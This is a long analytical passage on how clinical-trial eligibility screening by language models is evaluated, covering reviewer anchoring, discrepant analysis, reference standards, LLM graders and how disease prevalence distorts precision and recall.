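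The TrialGPT evaluation described earlier may have had a similar problem. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, three physicians produced the eligibility labels used to score the model and judged its explanations in the same exercise, marking 87.8% of the explanations correct. If they read an explanation before choosing a label, it could have influenced their choice.

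When few patients are eligible, even slight anchoring changes the scores. In the Alzheimer's study, the model flagged 12 patients, nine of whom were eligible, and missed two others. Suppose the reviewers had seen its answers and wrongly agreed with it on two of the 149 patients, one false positive and one miss. Precision would have been 10/12, or 83%, instead of 75%, and recall 10/11, or 91%, instead of 82%.

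If *P* is the true precision and an otherwise accurate reviewer accepts a share *k* of the patients whom the model wrongly flagged, then

Measured precision = P + k(1 − P)

The reviewer in the 2023 study by den Hamer and colleagues saw the model's answers, and the measured precision was 0.71. If that reviewer accepted 20% of the wrong matches, the true precision was about 0.64. Nobody knows the actual percentage, but other clinicians could estimate it by relabelling the published cases blind.

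Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* that clinicians can also trust a model too little. A reviewer who expects the model to be wrong may reject defensible answers, which will make the measured scores too low.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Laboratories have long used discrepant analysis to evaluate new tests, particularly DNA tests for infections. They run the new test and an older one on everybody, then run a third test on the people whose two results disagree. If the third test contradicts the older one, they change the reference label.

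FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows what goes wrong, using an invented group of 220 people whose true condition is known:

| New test | Older test | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

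The tests disagree about nine people, and the new test is right about eight of them. Correcting those eight labels changes its scores as follows:

| | Scored against the older test | After rechecking the disagreements | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Recall | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

This kind of rechecking can't lower the new test's scores. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the third test would raise agreement, which here would reach about 98% on average. The seven people both tests got wrong keep their wrong labels. Six of them have the condition, and leaving them out of the recall calculation makes recall look much better than it is.

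Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, calls the method unscientific because the new test helps determine who has the disease. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that this bias usually makes a test look better than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, agree that rechecking raises the scores, but show that the higher scores are not always further from the true values. In the FDA's example, precision moves closer to its true value but recall moves further away.

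Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, used this design to evaluate software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The software and the radiologist's original report agreed on 3,221 of 3,316 scans, 633 with a clot and 2,588 without, and the researchers took these shared findings as correct. Two readers re-examined the other 95 scans with access to the report and the software's output, and a third decided when they disagreed. Against the resulting reference, the software had 96.8% recall and 99.7% precision, and the radiologists had 91.6% recall and 98.6% precision.

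The readers upheld 60 of the 62 clots that only the software had reported, but only 23 of the 32 that only the radiologist had reported. (These counts add up to 94, one short of the 95 disagreements.) The software may have been right more often, but the readers also knew what it had reported, and 46 of the 60 clots were in the subsegmental arteries, the smallest category. Readers can disagree substantially about small clots and often overdiagnose them, as Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note, so a suggestion would probably influence them most in these cases.

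Nobody reread the 2,588 scans that both the software and the radiologists had called negative. If 1% of them showed a clot, the software would have missed 26 more cases and its recall would be 93.4%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues reply that shared errors would not have affected the comparison. They are right about which did better, since a clot that both missed lowers both recalls. But the software's recall would be lower than reported, and the comparison could be wrong if the software's output influenced the readers.

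Letting the reviewer see the model's output doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same software in which the radiologist who set the reference could also see its output. Specificity was 95.8% in that study and 99.9% in their own.

### When the model has a vote

Joslyn and colleagues criticise a study that compared commercial software with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs and ten cats. The researchers classified each finding as normal or abnormal by taking the median opinion of the software and, on average, fewer than six radiologists. Joslyn and colleagues call this circular, because the software's answers helped determine the reference used to judge them.

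The software's vote matters most when the radiologists are divided. Suppose four radiologists and the software vote on a finding, and the majority answer becomes the reference. If the radiologists split two to two, the software's answer becomes the reference and counts as correct even if it is wrong. When a finding is so unclear that all five are guessing, the radiologists split evenly 37.5% of the time. Overall, the software would match the reference on about 69% of such findings (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5), but it would match an independent label on only 50%.

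Each radiologist's vote also counted towards the reference, so the radiologists had a similar advantage. The bias therefore probably affected the software's absolute scores more than its ranking against the radiologists. The software's recall was only 0.69 even with its own vote included.

The study also reported results separately for clear and ambiguous findings, based on how much the readers, including the software, disagreed. If the software labeled a finding abnormal when every radiologist considered it normal, its mistake would make an easy finding look more ambiguous. Joslyn and colleagues would prefer an independent measure of difficulty, such as confirmed diagnoses that radiologists often miss.

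In pre-screening, a model can influence the reference even if its answers don't count as labels. Suppose a nurse screens every chart, and a doctor rereads only the charts that the model flagged and the nurse rejected. Of 20 eligible patients, the nurse finds 12 and the model finds 15, with nine found by both. The doctor adds the six that only the model found, so the reference lists 18 eligible patients. The model's measured recall is 15/18, or 83%, but its true recall is 15/20, or 75%, because the reference omits the two patients that both missed. The FDA advises against reference procedures that use the new test's result to decide whether to do a further test.

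### A trial-matching score that rose from 88.0% to 92.7%

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2024), in *End-To-End Clinical Trial Matching with Large Language Models*, built a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to find cancer trials for a patient and check the eligibility criteria one by one. They tested the eligibility checks on 51 invented patients, each paired with one trial, for a total of 1,589 criteria. For each criterion, five physicians independently judged the patient eligible, ineligible, or impossible to assess from the record. The majority answer was the reference, and GPT-4o matched it on 1,398 criteria, or 88.0%.

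Three of the five physicians then discussed the 191 mismatches with the model's explanations in front of them. They accepted the model's answer in 75 cases, which raised its accuracy to 1,473 of 1,589, or 92.7%, without any change in its answers. The abstract correctly says the procedure used feedback from the model to refine the human labels, but the result is easily misread as human feedback improving the model. Kern cites a study with the same two figures as evidence that corrective human input improves classification, and writes that "manual feedback increased performance".

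If the physicians had corrected the model and it had answered again, 92.7% would be its score on questions it had already been corrected on. Researchers would need new patients to find out whether it had improved. Kern's own system has this limitation, because the 90 cases on which it scored 100% include the ones that led Kern to accept "pancreatic cancer" as a diagnosis.

Because Ferber and colleagues changed the labels instead, 92.7% is a new mark for the same answers. Whether it is a better estimate than 88.0% depends on whether the 75 changes were right and on how many of the 1,398 agreements were wrong. Most of the changes concerned missing information:

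| Original majority answer | Revised answer | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Unknown | 56 |
| Ineligible | Unknown | 6 |
| Eligible | Ineligible | 8 |
| Ineligible | Eligible | 5 |

(The text gives six for the last row, but only five fits the total of 75 and the stated 6.7%.)

GPT-4o was instructed to assume that an illness not mentioned in the record was absent, unless the trial required doctors to have explicitly ruled it out, and to answer "unknown" if the patient's symptoms made the illness plausible. Ferber and colleagues mention no such rule for the physicians. The physicians may therefore have made some of their 62 changes to "unknown" because they adopted the model's rule after reading its explanations, not because they were correcting mistakes. When the criteria that the model answered "unknown" are excluded, accuracy rose only from 96.5% to 97.4%.

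All three physicians who reviewed the mismatches co-authored the paper. Two of them had helped write the patient descriptions, and one of those two had also designed the experiments. They probably understood the cases very well, but they knew which answer was the model's.

If all 75 changes were right but 75 of the 1,398 agreements (5.4%) were wrong, the model's true accuracy would still be 88.0%. Rechecking a random 150 agreements would have reduced the uncertainty about accuracy. If the physicians had found no errors in that sample, the 1,398 agreements would probably contain at most about 28 errors, which would put accuracy at 90.9% or higher.

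Ferber and colleagues also conclude that their system can outperform qualified doctors. Under their revised labels, however, the physicians' original majority answer was right on 1,514 criteria, or 95.3%, compared with 92.7% for the model. An individual physician may well have scored lower than the five-physician majority, but the paper's accuracy figures don't show that.

### Mistakes that the model reveals

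A model can also help find blind reviewers' mistakes. If it quotes a line about dialysis that the reviewer overlooked, anyone can check the quote within seconds. If the blind labels can't be changed, these correct findings count as model errors. As a model becomes more accurate, reviewer mistakes account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

In Ferber and colleagues' study, 13 of the physicians' 75 changes switched a label between eligible and ineligible, even though the original label had been the majority answer of five people. In the embolism study, two of the 60 clots that the radiologists had missed were in the large central or lobar arteries. The software is unlikely to have persuaded experienced readers to see large clots that weren't there.

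*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* recommends that models cite the passages behind their decisions, partly because this helps people correct the model's mistakes. The citations can also help reviewers correct their own mistakes.

When a reviewer corrects a label after seeing the model's answer, researchers should trust the correction only as far as the evidence supports it. A note recording that dialysis began last month excludes a patient from a heart failure trial that bars dialysis patients, whether the reviewer or the model found the note. An argument that a patient's hallucinations come from Alzheimer's and not from Lewy body disease could be persuasive and still wrong. It is therefore sensible to change a blind label when the model points to a fact the reviewer overlooked, and to send disputes about judgement to someone who has not seen the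 model's argument.

### Designs that limit the bias

The simplest safeguard is to have clinicians label the charts blind, save those labels, and only then show them the model's answers. Ferber and colleagues did this and published the scores from both stages along with the types of change, so readers can see how much the second stage contributed. The FDA is stricter. It recommends reporting the original comparison and listing the results of any rechecks separately, without using them to revise the scores.

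Researchers can also hide which answer came from the model. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* did this with 70 invented primary care records. GPT-4 and a clinician each summarised every record, and three clinicians who had not previously seen the record or its summaries rated both summaries without knowing who had written which.

For eligibility labels, an adjudicator could see the blind reviewers' answer and the model's answer in random order, each with the passage that supports it. The reviewers would have to note the passages they relied on, which takes extra time. Both answers would need the same short format, because a long, fluent explanation could reveal which one was the model's. The adjudicator should preferably not be one of the original reviewers, who might be reluctant to overturn their own labels.

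Neither safeguard finds the mistakes that the model and the reviewer share. For that, researchers have to recheck some of the agreements as well. Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which a perfectly accurate third test rechecks 200 from each of the four possible combinations of results:

| New test | Older test | Specimens | Positive among the 200 rechecked | Estimated true positives in the whole row |
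|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test's estimated recall is (1,710 + 240)/2,040, or 95.6%. Scoring it against the older test alone would give 90%, and correcting only the disagreements would give 98.6%. The estimate from the 800 rechecks is about as precise as one from using the third test on 1,450 specimens from the start.

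The saving would be smaller in pre-screening, where the model and the reviewer both reject most charts. A sample of 200 of those charts may contain none of the few eligible patients that both missed. The recheck would also usually be another chart review, which is imperfect. Mixing agreements and disagreements without telling the reviewer which are which would still help, as with the hidden rejections in the HealthBench search.

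The extra work can be modest. Ferber and colleagues could have rechecked all 191 disagreements and a random sample of 150 agreements, a total of 341 judgements, or about a fifth of the 1,589 criteria.

Researchers can also measure anchoring directly by randomly choosing which charts reviewers see with the model's answer and which they label blind, then comparing the labels. Randomisation is practical in pre-screening, since *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) cites two randomised trials of AI-assisted pre-screening. The labels could differ because of anchoring or because the model helped reviewers notice real mistakes. To separate these, researchers could replace some of the model's answers with ones they know to be wrong. If reviewers accepted 20% of the planted errors and made the same mistakes on 5% of the charts they labelled blind, the suggestions would account for about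 15 percentage points of that 20%. The planted errors would have to include difficult judgements as well as wrong ages and test results, because reviewers can check an age in the chart but may defer to the model on whether an abnormal result is clinically significant.

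## Judging a model against clinicians, and using models as reviewers

Researchers often report that a model matches or beats clinicians, although clinicians also decided which answers were right. No model can beat the clinicians who set the reference, because every difference from them counts as the model's mistake. Researchers therefore usually have a group with more expertise, time or people set the reference, then score both the model and a routine group, such as study staff, against it. A model that "beats clinicians" has come closer to the reference than the routine group did. Syed and colleagues used this design and found a recall of 82% for their model and 36% for the trial's own screener.

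The comparison is fair if the reference group is more accurate than the routine group and the model has no other reason to agree with the reference group. Three pre-screening studies meet these conditions to different degrees. The developers of TrialGPT compared it with the three physicians who had set the reference. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compares study staff with RECTIFIER, a GPT-4 system that screens patients for a heart failure trial. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Ravi Parikh of Emory University summarises a 2026 study in which he and his colleagues compared research coordinators working with and without AI.

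| Study | Who set the reference | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | Three physicians, by majority | GPT-4 and the same three physicians | Accuracy 0.873 for GPT-4, 0.887 to 0.900 for the physicians |
| RECTIFIER | One expert clinician | The GPT-4 system and trained study staff | Recall 92.3% against 90.1%, specificity 93.9% against 83.6% |
| Parikh and colleagues | Clinicians who did not know which charts came with AI help | Coordinators with AI, coordinators alone, AI alone | Accuracy 76% with AI and 71% without; AI alone did worse than coordinators |

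### Experts scored against their own consensus

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* evaluated TrialGPT against the majority label of three physicians on each of 1,015 criterion judgements for 53 invented patients. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 87.3% of these labels, which the paper describes as close to expert performance.

Each physician cast one of the three votes behind every label, and the model cast none. Having a vote made the physicians' scores too high for a fair comparison, as it did for the software in the veterinary X-ray study. But the physicians could also see the model's answers, which probably raised the model's score. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

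The physicians' scores give an idea of how often they disagreed. Whenever two agreed and one dissented, the dissenter lost a point, and the three physicians' shortfalls from 100% add up to about 32 percentage points. If the three never all chose different labels, they were unanimous on about 68% of the pairs, and two physicians picked at random agreed on about 79%. The model would have agreed with a typical single physician on between 77% of pairs, if its mistakes all fell on the unanimous ones, and 85%, if they all fell on the divided ones. It may therefore have differed from the physicians slightly more than they differed from one another, or considerably less.

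Some of the differences probably mattered little. The researchers examined 26 predictions that the physicians had marked incorrect and traced seven to overlap between the labels "not enough information" and "not applicable".

### One expert above the study staff

COPILOT-HF, the heart failure trial for which Unlu and colleagues built RECTIFIER, has 23 eligibility criteria. A database could settle ten of them, and the other 13 had to be answered from the notes. Trained study staff without clinical licences had already screened about 3,000 patients. An expert clinician then answered the same questions in a blinded review. The test set had 1,894 patients, and 1,509 of them had enough answers for an overall decision. Of these, 347 were ineligible according to the expert's answers. RECTIFIER wrongly accepted about 21 of the 347, and the staff wrongly accepted about 57.

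Most of the difference came from one criterion, whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure. The system agreed with the expert on it for 97.9% of 1,654 patients, and the staff did for 91.7%. On the other 12 criteria, the system and the staff performed about equally well.

Recognising symptomatic heart failure takes judgement. Unlu and colleagues describe an older woman with obesity who had swollen legs, breathlessness on exertion and raised pressures in her heart. Her doctor had written that she did not have heart failure, because a blood test for it was normal. The staff followed the note, but RECTIFIER concluded that she did. Unlu and colleagues think RECTIFIER was right, because the thresholds for that blood test are not well established in people with obesity. They are probably correct, but the staff had accurately recorded what the treating doctor thought. The staff's answer counts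 as a mistake only because the study ranked another clinician's opinion above that doctor's.

Unlu and colleagues list their reliance on a single expert as a limitation, and its effect could be larger than it sounds. On this criterion, the staff differed from the expert on about 137 patients and the system on about 35. The staff and the system would be equally accurate if the expert were wrong about 51 patients (3% of the total) on whom the system agreed with the expert and the staff did not.

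The system would have had to share all 51 mistakes, which isn't very likely. It did have one advantage over the staff, because the researchers chose how much text it would read at a time partly by checking which setting agreed better with the expert on earlier patients. Such a crude setting could hardly teach a model one clinician's individual errors, but repeatedly tuning a system's instructions against one person's answers might.

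### The same staff with and without AI

Parikh and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the same kind of reader with and without AI annotations. According to the abstract of their interim results, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, two research coordinators read the charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer in blocks of 20, and the researchers randomly assigned which blocks each coordinator saw with the annotations. The coordinators answered 13 questions about each chart, on topics such as cancer stage and earlier treatment. Two or three clinicians set the reference answers without knowing which coordinator had had the AI's help.

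In the final results, coordinators with AI got about 9.9 of the 13 answers right and coordinators alone about 9.2. Random mistakes in the reference can't have created this gap, because they affect both conditions equally and shrink the measured difference. If 10% of the reference answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong at random, a true difference of about six percentage points would show up as five. Mistakes that the clinicians shared with the AI are a bigger problem, because coordinators who followed the AI would get credit for repeating them.

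The AI helped most with biomarkers (measurable features of a tumour that guide treatment), raising accuracy from 81% to 91%. It lowered accuracy for ECOG performance status, a score of how well a patient manages daily life. According to Parikh, staff did worse with the AI where it was badly wrong, and they did worse than the AI alone where it was right but they were sceptical. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, where teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

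AI help didn't save time in the full study, where reviews took a median of about 37 minutes with or without it. After 74 charts, the median had been 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 without. Parikh thinks staff stopped searching for information and spent the time checking the AI's work instead. TrialGPT's developers had reported a time saving of 42.6% in a much smaller test, in which two doctors, one of them the paper's first author, judged 36 patient-trial pairs. They got 35 right with TrialGPT and 33 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference.

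The AI in Parikh's study combined deep learning with hand-written rules and was not a current language model, so its results are weak evidence of how well AI does today. In the interim results, it got only 63.5% of the answers right by itself. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that Mendel.ai funded the work but had no role in the design or analysis.

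Before the trial, the two coordinators agreed with each other on 86% of answers, noticeably more often than either condition later agreed with the clinicians. Agreement figures alone can't show whether the coordinators shared some bad habits or the clinicians interpreted the questions differently.

### Tests that need no single right answer

Researchers can also ask whether a model differs from clinicians more than clinicians differ from one another. Nobody then has to decide which clinicians are right. Nancy Obuchowski, a statistician at the Cleveland Clinic, developed a test of this kind, now called interchangeability testing, for medical imaging. *Can electronic medical images replace hard-copy film?* (2001) applied it to the question of whether radiologists could read images on a screen instead of on film. For yes-or-no answers from a model, the calculation is

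Index = (how often the model and a clinician disagree) − (how often two clinicians disagree)

The researchers choose a limit in advance, say five percentage points, and call the model interchangeable with a clinician if the upper end of the index's confidence interval is below that limit.

This test is fairer to a very good model than precision and recall are. Suppose a clinician misses 10% of eligible patients and wrongly accepts 2% of ineligible ones, at a prevalence of 5%. The flawless model from the earlier example disagrees with this clinician on 2.4% of patients, while two such clinicians with unrelated mistakes disagree with each other on 4.6%. The index is −2.2 points, so the model passes easily, although its measured recall against one of these clinicians was only 0.70. If the two clinicians made exactly the same mistakes, however, they would never disagree, and the index would be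 +2.4 points.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a similar procedure for language models in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one of the people.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the person left out agrees better with the remaining people. If they do equally well, both get the point.
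3. Compare the model's share of points with the person's. The model may fall short by a set margin, because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
4. Repeat this with each person left out in turn. The model passes if it does significantly better than the person's share minus the margin for at least half of them.

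The person left out has no vote in the standard, so nobody has the advantage that TrialGPT's physicians had.

When few patients are eligible, both tests can pass a program that rejects everyone. In the example of clinicians A and B, each accepted four of 100 patients, and they disagreed on four. A program that rejected everyone would also disagree with each of them on four patients. Its index would be exactly zero, so with enough patients it would count as interchangeable with a clinician. It would also pass the alternative annotator test, because it can lose points only on the 4% of patients whom the left-out clinician accepted, and the margin for experts is 20%.

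Researchers can prevent this by comparing positive agreement instead, which is 0.5 between A and B and zero between the program and either of them. They could also restrict the test to patients whom the model or at least one clinician accepted. Both approaches require several clinicians who labelled the same charts blind. Den Hamer and colleagues had one reviewer and Unlu and colleagues had one expert, so neither study could have used these tests with its expert labels alone.

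### Language models as reviewers

All these designs take a lot of clinicians' time, so researchers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that judges another model's answers. In HealthBench, physicians who judged the same chatbot answers disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, so a grader that disagrees with a physician about that often may be no worse than a second physician.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) is a system for grading hospital summaries. It splits a summary into short statements, searches the patient's records for related facts, and has a language model decide whether the records support each statement. To test it, the researchers had clinicians label statements from the summaries of 100 patients as supported, not supported or not addressed. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. VeriFact agreed with a cleaned-up and adjudicated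 version of the clinicians' labels on up to 92.7% of statements, and Chung and colleagues suggest that it does this task better than the average clinician.

The two percentages measure different things. Both clinicians' mistakes lower their agreement with each other, whereas adjudication removes many of the mistakes from a reference. If two equally good clinicians agree 88.5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, each is right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than VeriFact. Since 88.5% was the highest agreement, the average clinician may well be right less than 94% of the time, so VeriFact could still be better than average. Scoring individual clinicians against labels they had not helped to set would test this more directly.

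*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a "jury" of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists first agreed on their own diagnosis for each case. They then scored 330 other diagnoses of these cases, 300 by language models and 30 by the ward doctors, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The jury scored the same diagnoses, and its score was the average of the three models' scores. The researchers gave the jury the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer, so it had to compare two diagnoses rather than make its own.

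A second set of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses using the same information as the jury. The table compares the jury and these specialists with the original panels. The rank correlation is 1 if two reviewers put the diagnoses in the same order of quality, and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Quality scored | Jury: points below original panels | Second panels: points below original panels | Jury: rank correlation | Second panels: rank correlation |
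|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury was much stricter than the original panels, but its ranking of the diagnoses was closer to theirs than the second panels' ranking was. This also held when Rouillard and colleagues looked only at the 30 diagnoses that everyone had scored, though the uncertainty is large with so few diagnoses.

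Rouillard and colleagues then calibrated the jury with isotonic regression, which maps each jury score to the panel score that usually goes with it, without reversing the order of any two jury scores. If the panels gave an average of 3 to diagnoses that the jury scored 2, a 2 becomes a 3. Calibration removed the average gap and reduced the typical error for the diagnosis score from 1.4 points to 1.0. They report that the calibrated jury matched or outperformed the second panels on every measure. This was expected for the average gap, because they had fitted the jury to the original panels, not the second ones. The uncalibrated rank correlations are better evidence for the jury because they involved no fitting.

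The jury also seldom called a dangerous diagnosis safe. Of the diagnoses that the original panels considered risky, it scored 4.2% at least three points safer, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. These percentages fit about four of 95 diagnoses and two of 12, so the comparison depends on very few cases. Using three models was also not much safer than using one. At least one model misjudged eight of these diagnoses, and two or more misjudged five of the eight, so averaging couldn't remove the error.

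Results were less encouraging in an evaluation of clinical support in Rwanda, cited by Rouillard and colleagues, where even the best model graders reached expert level on only four of 11 criteria. Some graders were too harsh and others too lenient, and they did worse on text in Kinyarwanda. The models in these studies are now more than a year behind the best ones, so current graders may well do better.

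### What a grader takes over from clinicians

The main objection to fitting a grader to clinicians is that it will learn their mistakes. A grader that exactly reproduced the reviewer in the example above would also give the flawless model a recall of 0.70, and grading another 100,000 patients would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

Rouillard and colleagues' results show how this could happen. The second panels gave lower scores than the original ones on all four qualities, although the difference was clear only for reasoning. If the second panels were right, calibration made the jury too lenient. The jury also treated the panel's diagnosis as correct, so if a panel was wrong, the jury would have marked down any model that got the diagnosis right. The panels disagreed with the ward doctors on 137 of the 300 cases, and the ward doctors, who had met the patients, may sometimes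 have been right.

Defenders of graders can argue that clinicians make two kinds of mistakes, habits and slips, and that fitting a grader to their scores passes on mainly the habits. One panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score because it overlooked tuberculosis on the list. At least one model in the jury read the list correctly, and the comparison counted this as the model's error. Isotonic regression couldn't have passed that slip on to the jury, because it only adjusts the scale of the scores and doesn't use the details of individual cases.

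The reply is stronger for ranking models than for measuring how good any one is. If a grader is equally lenient towards every model, their order won't change. In Rouillard and colleagues' study, the jury and the panels ranked eight sources of diagnoses similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. The jury's models did not noticeably favour diagnoses from their own company's models, with an average difference of at most 0.04 points. But a grader can misread a chart in the same way as the model it is grading without favouring that model, and in pre-screening this would hide the errors researchers want to find.

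Researchers can limit the effect of the grader's errors by having clinicians check a random sample of its marks. Suppose a grader marks 90% of a model's 3,000 eligibility decisions as correct. Clinicians then label a random 200 of those decisions blind and find that the grader's figure is four points too high for that sample. The corrected accuracy is 86%. The clinicians are still the reference, so their own errors still affect the result, but they read 200 charts instead of 3,000.

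A grader can also help decide which cases clinicians should review. Rouillard and colleagues had a jury score the safety of AI diagnoses, using the ward doctors' diagnoses as the correct answers. Specialists disagreed with the ward most often on the cases where the AI diagnoses scored low. More than half of the 300 cases went to the panels because of these low scores. Selecting cases this way finds mistakes efficiently, but the selected cases can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are.

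### Enrolment as a yardstick

Enrolment records are a poor reference for individual patients, but they are more useful for comparing two screening methods when patients are randomly assigned to them. The Mass General Brigham trial of RECTIFIER described earlier, published in JAMA, randomly assigned 4,476 patients. According to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025), 20.4% of patients in the AI-assisted group were found eligible and 1.6% enrolled, compared with 12.7% and 0.9% in the manual group.

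Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes the procedure. In one group, RECTIFIER assessed the charts and staff quickly reviewed those it passed. In the other group, staff reviewed the charts by hand. Navigators phoned the eligible patients from both groups without knowing how they had been screened.

Because patients were assigned at random, the two groups should have contained about the same share of eligible patients. If everyone found eligible in the AI-assisted group really was eligible, staff working by hand found at most about 62% of the eligible patients in their group during the study (12.7/20.4). This gives an upper limit on the recall of manual screening without anyone labeling all 4,476 charts.

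Enrolments are a rough check on whether the additional patients were eligible. Of those found eligible, 7.6% enrolled in the AI-assisted group (35 of 458) and 6.7% in the manual group (19 of 284). If the additional 174 patients had all been ineligible, the AI-assisted group should have had about 19 enrolments, as the manual group did. However, the numbers are small, and the ratio of enrolments between the groups is about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.05 to 3.2.

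The trial therefore gives good evidence that this way of working found more patients for this heart failure trial, but it doesn't show that RECTIFIER judges eligibility better than staff do. The primary outcome was the time it took to determine that a patient was eligible, and screening ran for a set period, so staff may not have reached the charts of some eligible patients in the manual group. A faster screener would have done better on this measure even with the same judgement.

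In both groups, eligibility was also a staff judgment. Staff who reviewed the charts that RECTIFIER had passed could have been inclined to agree with it, which would raise the 20.4%. The enrolment figures are better protected, because the navigators didn't know which group a patient was in and the patient had to agree to join, but this doesn't affect the eligibility decisions made before the call. Mass General Brigham notes that three of the researchers, including the lead author, had recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare.

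The cost comparison has a similar gap. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) puts RECTIFIER's cost at $0.11 per patient, against an estimated $34.75 for traditional screening in a large late-stage trial. The $0.11 covers the model's computing but not the staff who recheck its answers.

The trial's results also don't show how many eligible patients RECTIFIER wrongly rejected, because staff rechecked only the charts it had passed.

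## Comparing precision and recall across studies

Den Hamer and colleagues reported a precision of 0.71 and Syed and colleagues reported 0.75, but these figures are not directly comparable because the studies had different proportions of eligible cases. In den Hamer and colleagues' 2023 study, 45% of the patient-trial pairs were eligible, compared with 7% of the patients in Syed and colleagues' Alzheimer's study. At 7%, den Hamer and colleagues' model would have had a precision of about 0.20. The way researchers choose cases, combine answers and set the reference can change a figure this much without any counting error or change in the model.

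### How common eligible patients are

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.98, and screens 10,000 patients:

| Share eligible | Eligible patients found | Ineligible patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 198 | 0.29 |
| 7% | 574 | 186 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 3,280 | 120 | 0.96 |

With *p* as the prevalence, *s* the recall and *c* the specificity, the calculation is

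Precision = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The next table uses this formula to restate published results for five systems at a common prevalence of 7.4%, the prevalence in the Alzheimer's study (11 of 149 patients). *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening* (Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues, 2021) tested one of them, IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, on breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Another is VERDICT, the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*. It uses a language model to translate the criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas, and a solver program then works out the decision.

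| System | Share eligible in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECTIFIER, heart failure trial | 77% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| VERDICT with GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, Alzheimer's trial | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| den Hamer and colleagues' model | 45% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Watson, without human help | 18% | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Mistral 7B moves from third place to first in the last column, but neither of the last two columns is a ranking of the models. The Alzheimer's study had only three false positives among 138 ineligible patients, so the true specificity could easily be 94%, which would give a precision of about 0.5.

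The formula also assumes that ineligible patients are equally hard to recognise in every dataset. Suppose a database filter removes 6,000 people of the wrong age or diagnosis from the 10,000 patients in the 7% row, and the model would have rejected all of them anyway. The model still finds 574 eligible patients and flags 186 ineligible ones, so its precision stays at 0.76. But prevalence rises to 17.5%, and specificity falls from 98% to 94% even though the model's answers haven't changed. VERDICT's ineligible cases came from the ten best-ranked trials for each patient, and den Hamer and colleagues' came from a registry search that had already matched disease and age. Both sets were probably harder to classify than an ordinary hospital list, so the last column likely underrates those two systems.

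Prevalence affects measured recall too, once reviewers make mistakes, as the example of the flawless model showed.

### Scores for criteria, trials and patients

Small errors on single criteria add up over a whole trial. Den Hamer and colleagues' trials had 28 criteria on average. If a model's errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate on each criterion gets all 28 right in about 75% of trials (0.99²⁸), and one that is 95% accurate does so in about 24%. A model would need 99.6% accuracy on each criterion to get all 28 right in 90% of trials.

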